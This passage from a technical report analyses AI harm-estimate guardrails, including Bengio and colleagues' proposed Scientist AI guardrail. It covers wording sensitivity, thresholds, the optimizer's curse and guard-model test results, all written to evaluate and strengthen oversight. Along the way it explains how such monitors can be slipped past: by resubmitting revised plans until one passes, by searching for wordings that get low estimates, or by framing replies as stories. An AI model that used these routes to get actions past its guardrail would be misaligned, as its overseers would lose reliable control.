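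Putting four worked examples in the prompt, without any training, had an even stronger effect. With carefully chosen examples, reordering the options changed only 2.1% of verdicts, and the model sided with both narrators in 26.8% of conflicts. But it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts. With randomly chosen examples, reordering changed 4.3% of verdicts, still fewer than after training, but the model accepted the user's framing in 81.4% of posts.

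De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict accepts the premises in the question because that is the easiest way to reach one. They did not test this explanation directly. Two variations of the training, one with artificial dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning, likewise raised consistency without improving judgment. All the results come from one small model with a single training run for each version, and they concern moral advice, not estimates of harm. The training also didn't directly reward consistent verdicts. The experiment shows that consistency can rise without better judgment, but not that every attempt to raise it will have this result.

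### Which remedies improved both

Pinneri and Louizos's training reduced flips and raised accuracy for five of their six guard models, without human labels. A simple calculation shows how steadier judgments can become more accurate and why the gain is limited. Suppose a judge is right under 70% of wordings in 80 cases out of 100, and under only 30% in the other 20. On average, the judge gets 62 cases right with a single wording and about 70 with a majority vote over five independent wordings. With a vote over a very large number of wordings, it gets 80 right and the other 20 wrong, because it misjudges those 20 under most wordings.

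In the 20 difficult cases, the same vote lowers the judge's chance of being right from 30% to 16% with five wordings, and toward zero as more are added. With enough wordings, the judge answers consistently on every case but gets a fifth of them wrong, and adding more wordings doesn't help identify those cases. Removing random variation therefore improves accuracy only in cases where the judge's most common answer is correct.

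The remedies that can go further use human judgments. In Weng, Li and Martin's experiment, labels from the first benchmark improved the averaged scores on both benchmarks, and part of RULERS's advantage came from 200 human scores. But Gemma-4 learned from its own preferences, and these contained no outside evidence about which moral verdicts were right.

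## What do these findings imply for a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm?

The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues proposed for Scientist AI in July 2026 would decide what to release by comparing estimated probabilities of harm. Its central part, the Predictor, is a neural network that estimates how likely a statement is to be true, given a fixed body of training data. Ordinary software around it, called the scaffold, sends it questions and decides whether to release the answers. The same setup could vet the replies and actions of other AI systems.

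### The guardrail rule

The designers first describe a harmful event H in ordinary language, such as "the system has copied itself to an outside server". Before releasing an output, the scaffold asks the Predictor how likely H is if it releases the output and how likely H is if it withholds it. It converts both probabilities to log-odds, written "logit", and subtracts:

increase = logit P(H if released) − logit P(H if withheld)

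A negative result counts as zero. The guardrail withholds the output if the increase reaches a threshold α, which the designers choose.

An increase of 1 in the log-odds of harm multiplies the odds by about 2.7. With α = 1, if withholding an output carries a 0.5% risk of harm, the guardrail releases it only if the estimated risk of release is less than 1.35%. If withholding carries a 20% risk, the limit is 40%, and if it carries a one-in-a-million risk, the limit is 2.7 in a million. When the harm is rare, a tiny absolute error in the estimate can therefore change whether the guardrail releases an output.

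The rule assumes that withholding is the safe option. Bengio and colleagues say that the threshold needs separate analysis where doing nothing is itself risky, such as when a chatbot withholds first-aid instructions from someone who is bleeding. A guardrail for an agent would also need a cautious default action.

The threshold α also applies to only one release at a time. Ten releases that each raise the log-odds by 0.3 would all pass, but if the increases add up, they would raise a 0.5% risk to about 9%. The proposal therefore sets a second limit on the added risk over the whole period of use. It suggests dividing that limit among the releases, for example as a running budget, and leaves the details to future work.

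### How wording changes the decision

Suppose the Predictor estimates a 0.5% risk from withholding a chatbot's reply and a 0.8% risk from releasing it. The table shows what happens if a second wording doubles the estimate for releasing to 1.6%, depending on how the estimate for withholding changes.

| Effect of the wording | Risk if withheld | Risk if released | Increase | Decision at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
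| First wording | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.47 | Release |
| Doubles the release estimate only | 0.5% | 1.6% | 1.17 | Withhold |
| Doubles both estimates | 1.0% | 1.6% | 0.48 | Release |
| Adds 0.8 points to both estimates | 1.3% | 1.6% | 0.21 | Release |

The first two rows lead to opposite decisions about the same reply. In the third row, the wording affects both estimates similarly, so its effect almost cancels out. It would cancel exactly if the wording moved both log-odds by the same amount. A guardrail with a fixed limit of 1% doesn't cancel the effect of wording and would block the reply in the third row.

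An error that adds the same number of percentage points to both estimates doesn't cancel out, and it can hide a real danger. If the true risks are 0.5% for withholding a reply and 1.6% for releasing it, adding 0.8 points to each reduces the increase in log-odds from 1.17 to 0.62, and the guardrail releases a reply it should withhold. An estimator with a minimum answer has a similar effect. Jev, the commercial probability model that answered only in whole percentages and never gave zero, would report a one-in-a-million risk as 1%. If its estimate for withholding were 1%, its estimate for releasing would have to reach 3% before a guardrail with α = 1 withheld the reply.

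Whether a wording effect cancels depends on where the wording appears. Both questions include the description of H and the background to the case, so an unusually strict reading of "harm" should raise both estimates. The tendency to overestimate the probability of whatever outcome the question names should also raise both. The text of a chatbot's reply, or an agent's description of its plan, matters only if the scaffold releases it. Some guard models were more lenient towards replies written as stories, and an effect of that kind would remain after the subtraction. The experiments on wording collected one judgment per case, not a pair of estimates, so they don't show how much would cancel in practice.

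Subtraction can also make the result noisier. If each estimate varies between wordings with variance σ² in log-odds, and the two deviations have correlation ρ, then:

variance of the increase = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

The variance of the increase is smaller than σ² only when ρ is above 0.5. If the deviations are independent, the increase varies more than either estimate does.

### Ambiguity kept as uncertainty

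Bengio and colleagues address ambiguous wording with a property they call semantic coverage. A Predictor has semantic coverage for a set of questions if it never confidently rules out the intended reading unless the data logically justify it. The probability then includes any uncertainty about meaning, and a dangerous reading makes the guardrail more likely to withhold the output.

For example, suppose H is "the user is injured" and a chatbot has drafted a reply about fasting. "Injured" could mean only physical wounds, such as those from a fall after fainting, or any damage to health. Suppose that if the scaffold withholds the reply, the risk is 0.2% on both readings. If the scaffold releases it, the risk is 0.3% on the narrow reading and 2% on the broad one. The Predictor's estimate for each action is an average of the risks on the two readings, weighted by the probability it assigns to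 each reading.

| Probability given to the broad reading | Estimated risk if released | Increase | Decision at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30% | 0.41 | Release |
| 10% | 0.47% | 0.86 | Release |
| 50% | 1.15% | 1.76 | Withhold |
| 100% | 2.00% | 2.32 | Withhold |

If the Predictor gives both readings equal weight, the guardrail withholds the reply, which is the caution the proposal intends. In the second row, the Predictor still gives the broad reading 10%, but the guardrail releases the reply, even if the designers meant the broad reading. It would withhold the reply only if that reading had a weight of about 14% or more. Semantic coverage is therefore not enough unless the weights are also roughly right.

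The proposal assumes rather than proves that a trained Predictor will have semantic coverage. Under Assumption 4.11, "adequate natural language semantics", coverage will come with enough data and computing power. One argument for the assumption is that existing language models already understand text well, and a Predictor close to its training target should be at least comparable. Another is that a statement has to fit many kinds of evidence at once. For example, "This mushroom is poisonous" has to account for laboratory measurements, hospital records, a French field guide and a forum post that denies it. A Predictor that gave the sentence an odd meaning would explain this evidence less well, and training would penalise it.

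The same existing models are also sensitive to wording, which weakens the first argument. A model can understand two paraphrases well enough to answer questions about both and still give them different probabilities. Bengio and colleagues themselves say that linguistic competence doesn't guarantee that a statement has its intended meaning inside the Predictor.

The argument from evidence is stronger for "poisonous" than for "harmful". Measurements can settle whether a mushroom is poisonous, but most of the evidence about what "harmful" means comes from how people use the word, and they disagree. A Predictor could represent that disagreement perfectly without learning which meaning the designers intended. The designers can reduce the problem by defining H as a concrete event, such as a hospital admission within a week. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of H to people and call it an important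 and very difficult question.

Coherent probabilities wouldn't solve the problem of paraphrases either. In the proposal's mathematics, every sentence is a separate variable, and the Predictor has to learn which sentences mean the same thing. It can coherently give 0.8% to one sentence and 1.6% to its paraphrase if it assigns some probability to only the second being true. The rules of probability require equal answers only once the Predictor assigns 100% probability to the sentences being equivalent.

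### Tests of the assumption

Bengio and colleagues call Assumption 4.11 an engineering premise and say that developers should test it on any Predictor they build. In Remark 4.12, they suggest pairs of questions that differ in one respect:

- Paraphrases and translations, which should get the same probability.
- Statements that contradict or imply each other, whose probabilities should obey the corresponding rules.
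- A claim stated as a fact and the same claim attributed to a speaker, which the Predictor should treat differently.
- Factual statements on subjects where the training data consist mostly of people's claims.

Researchers have already run tests much like the first two on current models. But Paleka and colleagues' cut-off is too lenient for rare harms. It would pass answers of 0.8% and 1.6% to two paraphrases, even though those answers lead to opposite decisions at α = 1. A tester should measure the change in the log-odds increase and check how often that change moves a case across α.

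These tests could also miss a confident misreading that persists across wordings. If the Predictor always interprets "injured" as physically wounded, it will give consistent answers across paraphrases and translations, and those answers can still satisfy every rule of probability. A tester could check for this by asking about "injured" and then about each reading spelled out. In the fasting example, a Predictor that gives weight to both readings would answer between 0.3% and 2%. An answer of exactly 0.3% would show that it had ignored the broad reading.

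### Margins and abstention

The proposal's other protection is to allow for the Predictor's errors. If the Predictor is known to be within 0.2 percentage points of its training target and the highest acceptable risk is 1%, the scaffold can require an estimate below 0.8%. It can also abstain when the uncertainty is large.

A margin in percentage points offers little protection under a rule that compares log-odds. If the estimates of 0.8% and 0.5% could each be wrong by 0.4 points, the right figures might be 1.2% and 0.1%. The increase in log-odds would then be 2.5 instead of 0.47. Developers would need to limit the error in log-odds, which is much harder for rare events. The margin also covers only the difference between the Predictor's estimate and the best estimate its data allow. If the data contain little information about a hazard, even a perfect Predictor can underestimate it.

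The less steady the estimates are, the more harmless outputs a safety margin blocks. Suppose the estimated increase in risk varies with the wording, following a normal distribution around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.5. To release no more than 5% of outputs whose true increase is 1, the guardrail must withhold every output with an estimated increase of 0.18 or more. It then blocks about 36% of outputs that add no risk. If averaging over nine independent wordings cuts the standard deviation to 0.17, the threshold can rise to 0.73, and the guardrail blocks almost no harmless outputs. A bias shared by all nine wordings would need a separate margin.

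Abstention works only if the scaffold can identify unreliable estimates. A single answer of 0.8% doesn't show that another wording would have produced 1.6%. The scaffold would have to prompt the model with several wordings and treat a wide spread in the estimates as a reason to abstain, which the proposed rule doesn't require.

### Choosing the plan with the lowest estimate

The calculations so far concern one output at a time. A new problem arises when a system compares several options and picks the one that looks safest. Suppose an agent drafts 20 plans, each with a true risk of 2%, and the guardrail's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. Some plans will look safer than they are by luck, and choosing the lowest estimate picks out the luckiest. On average, the lowest of 20 such errors is 1.87 standard deviations below zero:

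logit(2%) − 1.87 × 0.5 = −3.89 − 0.93 = −4.83

This corresponds to a probability of about 0.8%, so the chosen plan looks less than half as risky as it is. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse.

The table shows how it grows with the number of plans, assuming the guardrail correctly estimates the risk of withholding at 0.5%. The true increase for every plan is then 1.40, so a guardrail with α = 1 should block them all.

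| Plans compared | Typical lowest estimate | Estimated increase | Chance that at least one plan passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.40 | 21% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 0.82 | 69% |
| 20 | 0.8% | 0.47 | 99% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.15 | Almost 100% |

A guardrail that stops about four in five of these plans will almost always let at least one through if an agent can submit 20. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because the agent could simply keep revising a plan until the guardrail accepts it. Someone who deliberately searches for wordings that get low harm estimates can make the error even larger.

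Choosing the plan with the lowest estimate can still be worthwhile when the plans differ in risk. If their true log-odds vary as much as the errors do, around an average corresponding to 2%, the chosen plan typically has a true risk of about 1.0%, half the 2%, but an estimated risk of only about 0.5%. The guardrail therefore shouldn't use the same estimate both to pick the plan and to approve it.

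A second estimate, made after the plan is chosen, would remove the effect of luck if its errors are independent of the first estimate's. Running the same text again may not make them independent, because an error caused by the plan's wording would recur. The scaffold should reword the plan before the second estimate and limit how many rejected plans an agent can replace.

Errors that all 20 plans share don't affect which one looks best. If the errors had a correlation of 0.75, the chosen plan's estimated risk would be 1.3% instead of 0.8%, ignoring the shared error.

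This matters for Scientist AI because the proposal allows the scaffold to use harm estimates when it chooses between predictions. Some predictions influence what they predict. Forecasting either a bank run or calm, for example, can help bring it about. If several predictions would each come true once published, the scaffold may prefer the one with the lowest estimated probability of H. Bengio and colleagues require such criteria to be explicit and open to audit, which makes the selection visible but doesn't correct the estimates.

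### What the safety theorem covers

The proposal includes a theorem about the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than the limit for the whole period of use. The theorem states:

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

The proof groups untrained Predictors by their distance from the training target. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can raise such a share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. These numbers are invented, since neither R nor C can be computed directly in practice.

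Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many wrong estimates that fit together. In their example, a chatbot damages the mental health of 100 users by sending each of them 100 critical replies, and the guardrail has to misjudge all 10,000. If 1% of Predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

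Evidence about wording suggests that the errors could be far from independent. A single habit, such as treating anything written as a story as less harmful, can affect thousands of replies. If 1% of Predictors had a habit that caused all 10,000 errors, the share of Predictors making all of those errors would be 1%. Bengio and colleagues recognise that a systematic misreading could make a Predictor dangerous, but they expect such misreadings to be rare because they would conflict with paraphrases and related statements in the training data. Current models have also seen huge numbers of paraphrases, yet some still respond differently to different styles. This casts some doubt on that expectation but doesn't settle the matter, because current models' training doesn't penalise such conflicts in the same way.

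The theorem also doesn't cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the non-profit organisation that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, lists one-off honest mistakes among the risks outside the argument. An estimate of 0.8% that should have been 1.6% is such a mistake. A single one may lead a guardrail to allow an action that does serious damage in one step, such as deleting a hospital's records. The theorem is about whether a Predictor will pursue a hidden goal, so developers need separate evidence that its estimates are accurate.

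### The most pessimistic plausible theory

An earlier proposal, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), handles uncertainty more cautiously. It compares the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, one of which is right. The average of the members' harm estimates can be too low if the right member is in the minority, but the highest estimate is always at least as high as the right member's.

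Almost any disaster is possible under some far-fetched theory, so the method uses only plausible theories. It ranks theories by their probability given the data, and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a set fraction of the total probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The table gives an invented example.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Fraction | Harm it predicts |
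|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60/60 = 1.00 | 0.5% |
| B | 25% | 25/85 = 0.29 | 1% |
| C | 10% | 10/95 = 0.11 | 6% |
| D | 5% | 5/100 = 0.05 | 30% |

The weighted average of the predictions is 2.65%. With a cut-off of 0.08, theories A, B and C are plausible and the bound on the risk is 6%. Lowering the cut-off to 0.04 makes theory D plausible too and raises the bound to 30%.

Bengio and colleagues proved in 2024 that the true risk stays below this bound at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that:

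cut-off < δ × prior probability of the true theory

A theory's prior probability is its probability before any data. If the true theory has a prior of one in a million and the designers accept a 1% chance of failure, the cut-off must be below one in 100 million. Very unlikely theories would then count as plausible, and some of them would predict disaster for almost any action.

A simulation showed this trade-off. An agent chose repeatedly among ten actions with uncertain rewards, and an "explosion" ended the game if a reward was too high. With a very low cut-off, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With a cut-off near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. With cut-offs in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average estimate. The simulation defined harm as a reward above a limit, so it didn't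 test how models interpret language.

If the theories include different readings of the word "harm", the 2024 method protects against ambiguity better than an average does. In the fasting example, the broad reading has a 10% probability, so it counts as plausible at a cut-off of 0.08. The bound on the probability of harm is therefore 2%, while the average is 0.47%. A guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the reply if it used the bound, but not if it used the average.

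This protection depends on an assumption much like semantic coverage. Bengio and colleagues assumed in 2024 that someone has specified harm, possibly in ordinary language, and that the probabilities of the theories already reflect any ambiguity in that specification. If the intended meaning is missing from the theories, the guarantee doesn't apply. Sensitivity to wording is part of two open problems they listed: how to turn a description in ordinary language into something with well-defined probabilities, and how to correct for the errors of a learned estimator.

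Their paper also compares a theory in which H means that harm occurred with one in which H means that someone recorded harm. As long as the records are correct, both theories predict the same data, so no amount of data changes their relative probability. If the cut-off for keeping theories is low enough, the guardrail keeps both and uses whichever predicts more harm. If it averaged their predictions instead, it would still weight the two theories as it did at the start.

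### Guardrails built on current models

Recent tests of working guardrails show that current models are far from the accuracy these proposals need. *OSGuard* (2026) tested how well guardrails could label single actions by computer-operating agents as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to act as the guardrail, labelled 60.2% of the actions correctly. It caught 48% of the unsafe actions, and 77% of the actions it labelled unsafe were in fact unsafe.

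DeAction, a guardrail from another research group, also ran on Sonnet 4.5 but did worse than the prompted guardrail on unsafe actions, with an F1 of 0.33 compared with 0.59. It did better on recordings of ordinary computer tasks. A guardrail's accuracy can therefore depend heavily on the model's instructions and the test cases, so developers can't infer accuracy from the model alone. Newer models may also do better.

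*What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested guard models on robot instructions that mentioned a harmful purpose with three degrees of explicitness. The guards flagged 92% to 98% of the instructions that stated the purpose outright. At the two less explicit levels, most guards flagged no more than 2%, while Llama Guard 3 flagged 6% and 33%. One robot model completed the task about 95% of the time even when the instruction stated the harm outright, so only the guard could have prevented the harm in those cases.

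The drop reflects more than wording, because a hint is weaker evidence of a harmful purpose than an open statement. How much of the drop is justified depends on how easily people recognise the hints. A harm estimator that treated ambiguity as uncertainty would probably give many of these instructions an intermediate probability of harm, so a cautious threshold could catch them.

The guardrails in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) come closest to a harm estimator because they use predictions of what will happen. A "world model" takes an agent's situation and a proposed action, and predicts whether a later state will be risky and which safety rules it will break. Giving these predictions a larger role did not steadily improve safety. Letting them constrain the agent sometimes gave useful protection, but the benefit varied between models and environments.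 It could also reduce the number of tasks the agents completed, and it cost much more to run. Asking a model what will happen is more relevant to a guardrail's task than asking it for a label, but it doesn't make the answers reliable.

### Would Scientist AI be less sensitive to wording?

Supporters of Scientist AI can reply that these results come from models trained differently. Developers train chatbots first to imitate human text and then to give answers that people like. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* attributes sycophancy to training models to please people. The Predictor would not start from a pre-trained language model, and nobody would reward it for pleasing users. Its training target also obeys the rules of probability by definition, so a Predictor close to that target would be nearly coherent.

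Some evidence supports this. In Cheung and colleagues' comparison, the version of Llama without chatbot training showed neither the preference for inaction nor the bias towards "no". But *OptimismBench* found that the probabilities that Qwen models gave for success and failure added up to a higher total before chatbot training than after it. Skipping chatbot training may therefore remove some biases and leave others.

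Bengio and colleagues also expect that the Predictor's quick answers may be incoherent and unreliable on unfamiliar questions. For harder questions, a second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements, such as "these files have a backup" and "someone will need them this week". The Predictor estimates their probabilities and averages over the possibilities. This could make an estimate depend more on the facts of a case and less on its phrasing, but a word that the Predictor misreads in every intermediate statement would still distort the result.

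LawZero had published no test of the complete design by late November 2026. Its list of research at that time included no results from a guardrail prototype, although the list may have been incomplete, since it omitted the July 2026 paper. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reported in September 2026 that the C$300 million would pay for more researchers and computing power, and described Scientist AI as still in development.

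The first version may also be closer to current models than the full design is. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that developers can attach to existing models, and one of its staff hopes to build its methods into other companies' systems. Bengio and colleagues suggest experiments that start from a pre-trained language model and retrain it with their objective. Such a model could retain the known weaknesses from its original training, so developers should assume it has them until tests show otherwise.

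In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. Greater ability would probably help the Predictor foresee the consequences of an action, but it can't make up for a vague definition of harm from the designers.

### Which findings carry over

The measured failures apply most directly to a guardrail that uses a current model as its judge, but the mathematics of thresholds and selection applies to any guardrail whose risk estimates contain error.

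| Finding | Guardrail on a current model | Scientist AI as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Style, language and prompt wording change judgments | Applies, but developers must measure the size on their own system | The tests apply, the measured rates don't |
| Identical runs can give different answers | Applies | Likely to some degree, since rounding affects any large neural network and the Explainer samples at random |
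| Probabilities of related statements break the rules | Applies | Training should reduce this, but nobody has shown how far |
| Chatbot training can create biases | Applies to models with that training | Applies only if developers start from such a model |
| People disagree about what counts as harm | Applies | Applies |
| Consistent answers can be wrong | Applies | Applies |
| Choosing the lowest estimate understates the risk | Applies | Applies wherever the scaffold or an agent chooses by estimated harm |

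Some of the most striking numbers don't apply to either kind of guardrail, including the flip rates on Reddit conflicts, which concern blame, and the 24-point swing on HarmBench, which is probably due in large part to copyright. Rates of agreement with annotators don't apply either, because they concern labels rather than forecasts.

Developers can already measure the remaining uncertainty for a guardrail on a current model. They can collect the two estimates that the rule compares, reword the parts that appear in only one of them, and count how often the decision changes. They can then repeat the test on the plans an agent selects, where low estimates are most likely to be errors. The same experiment on Scientist AI has to wait for a working Predictor.
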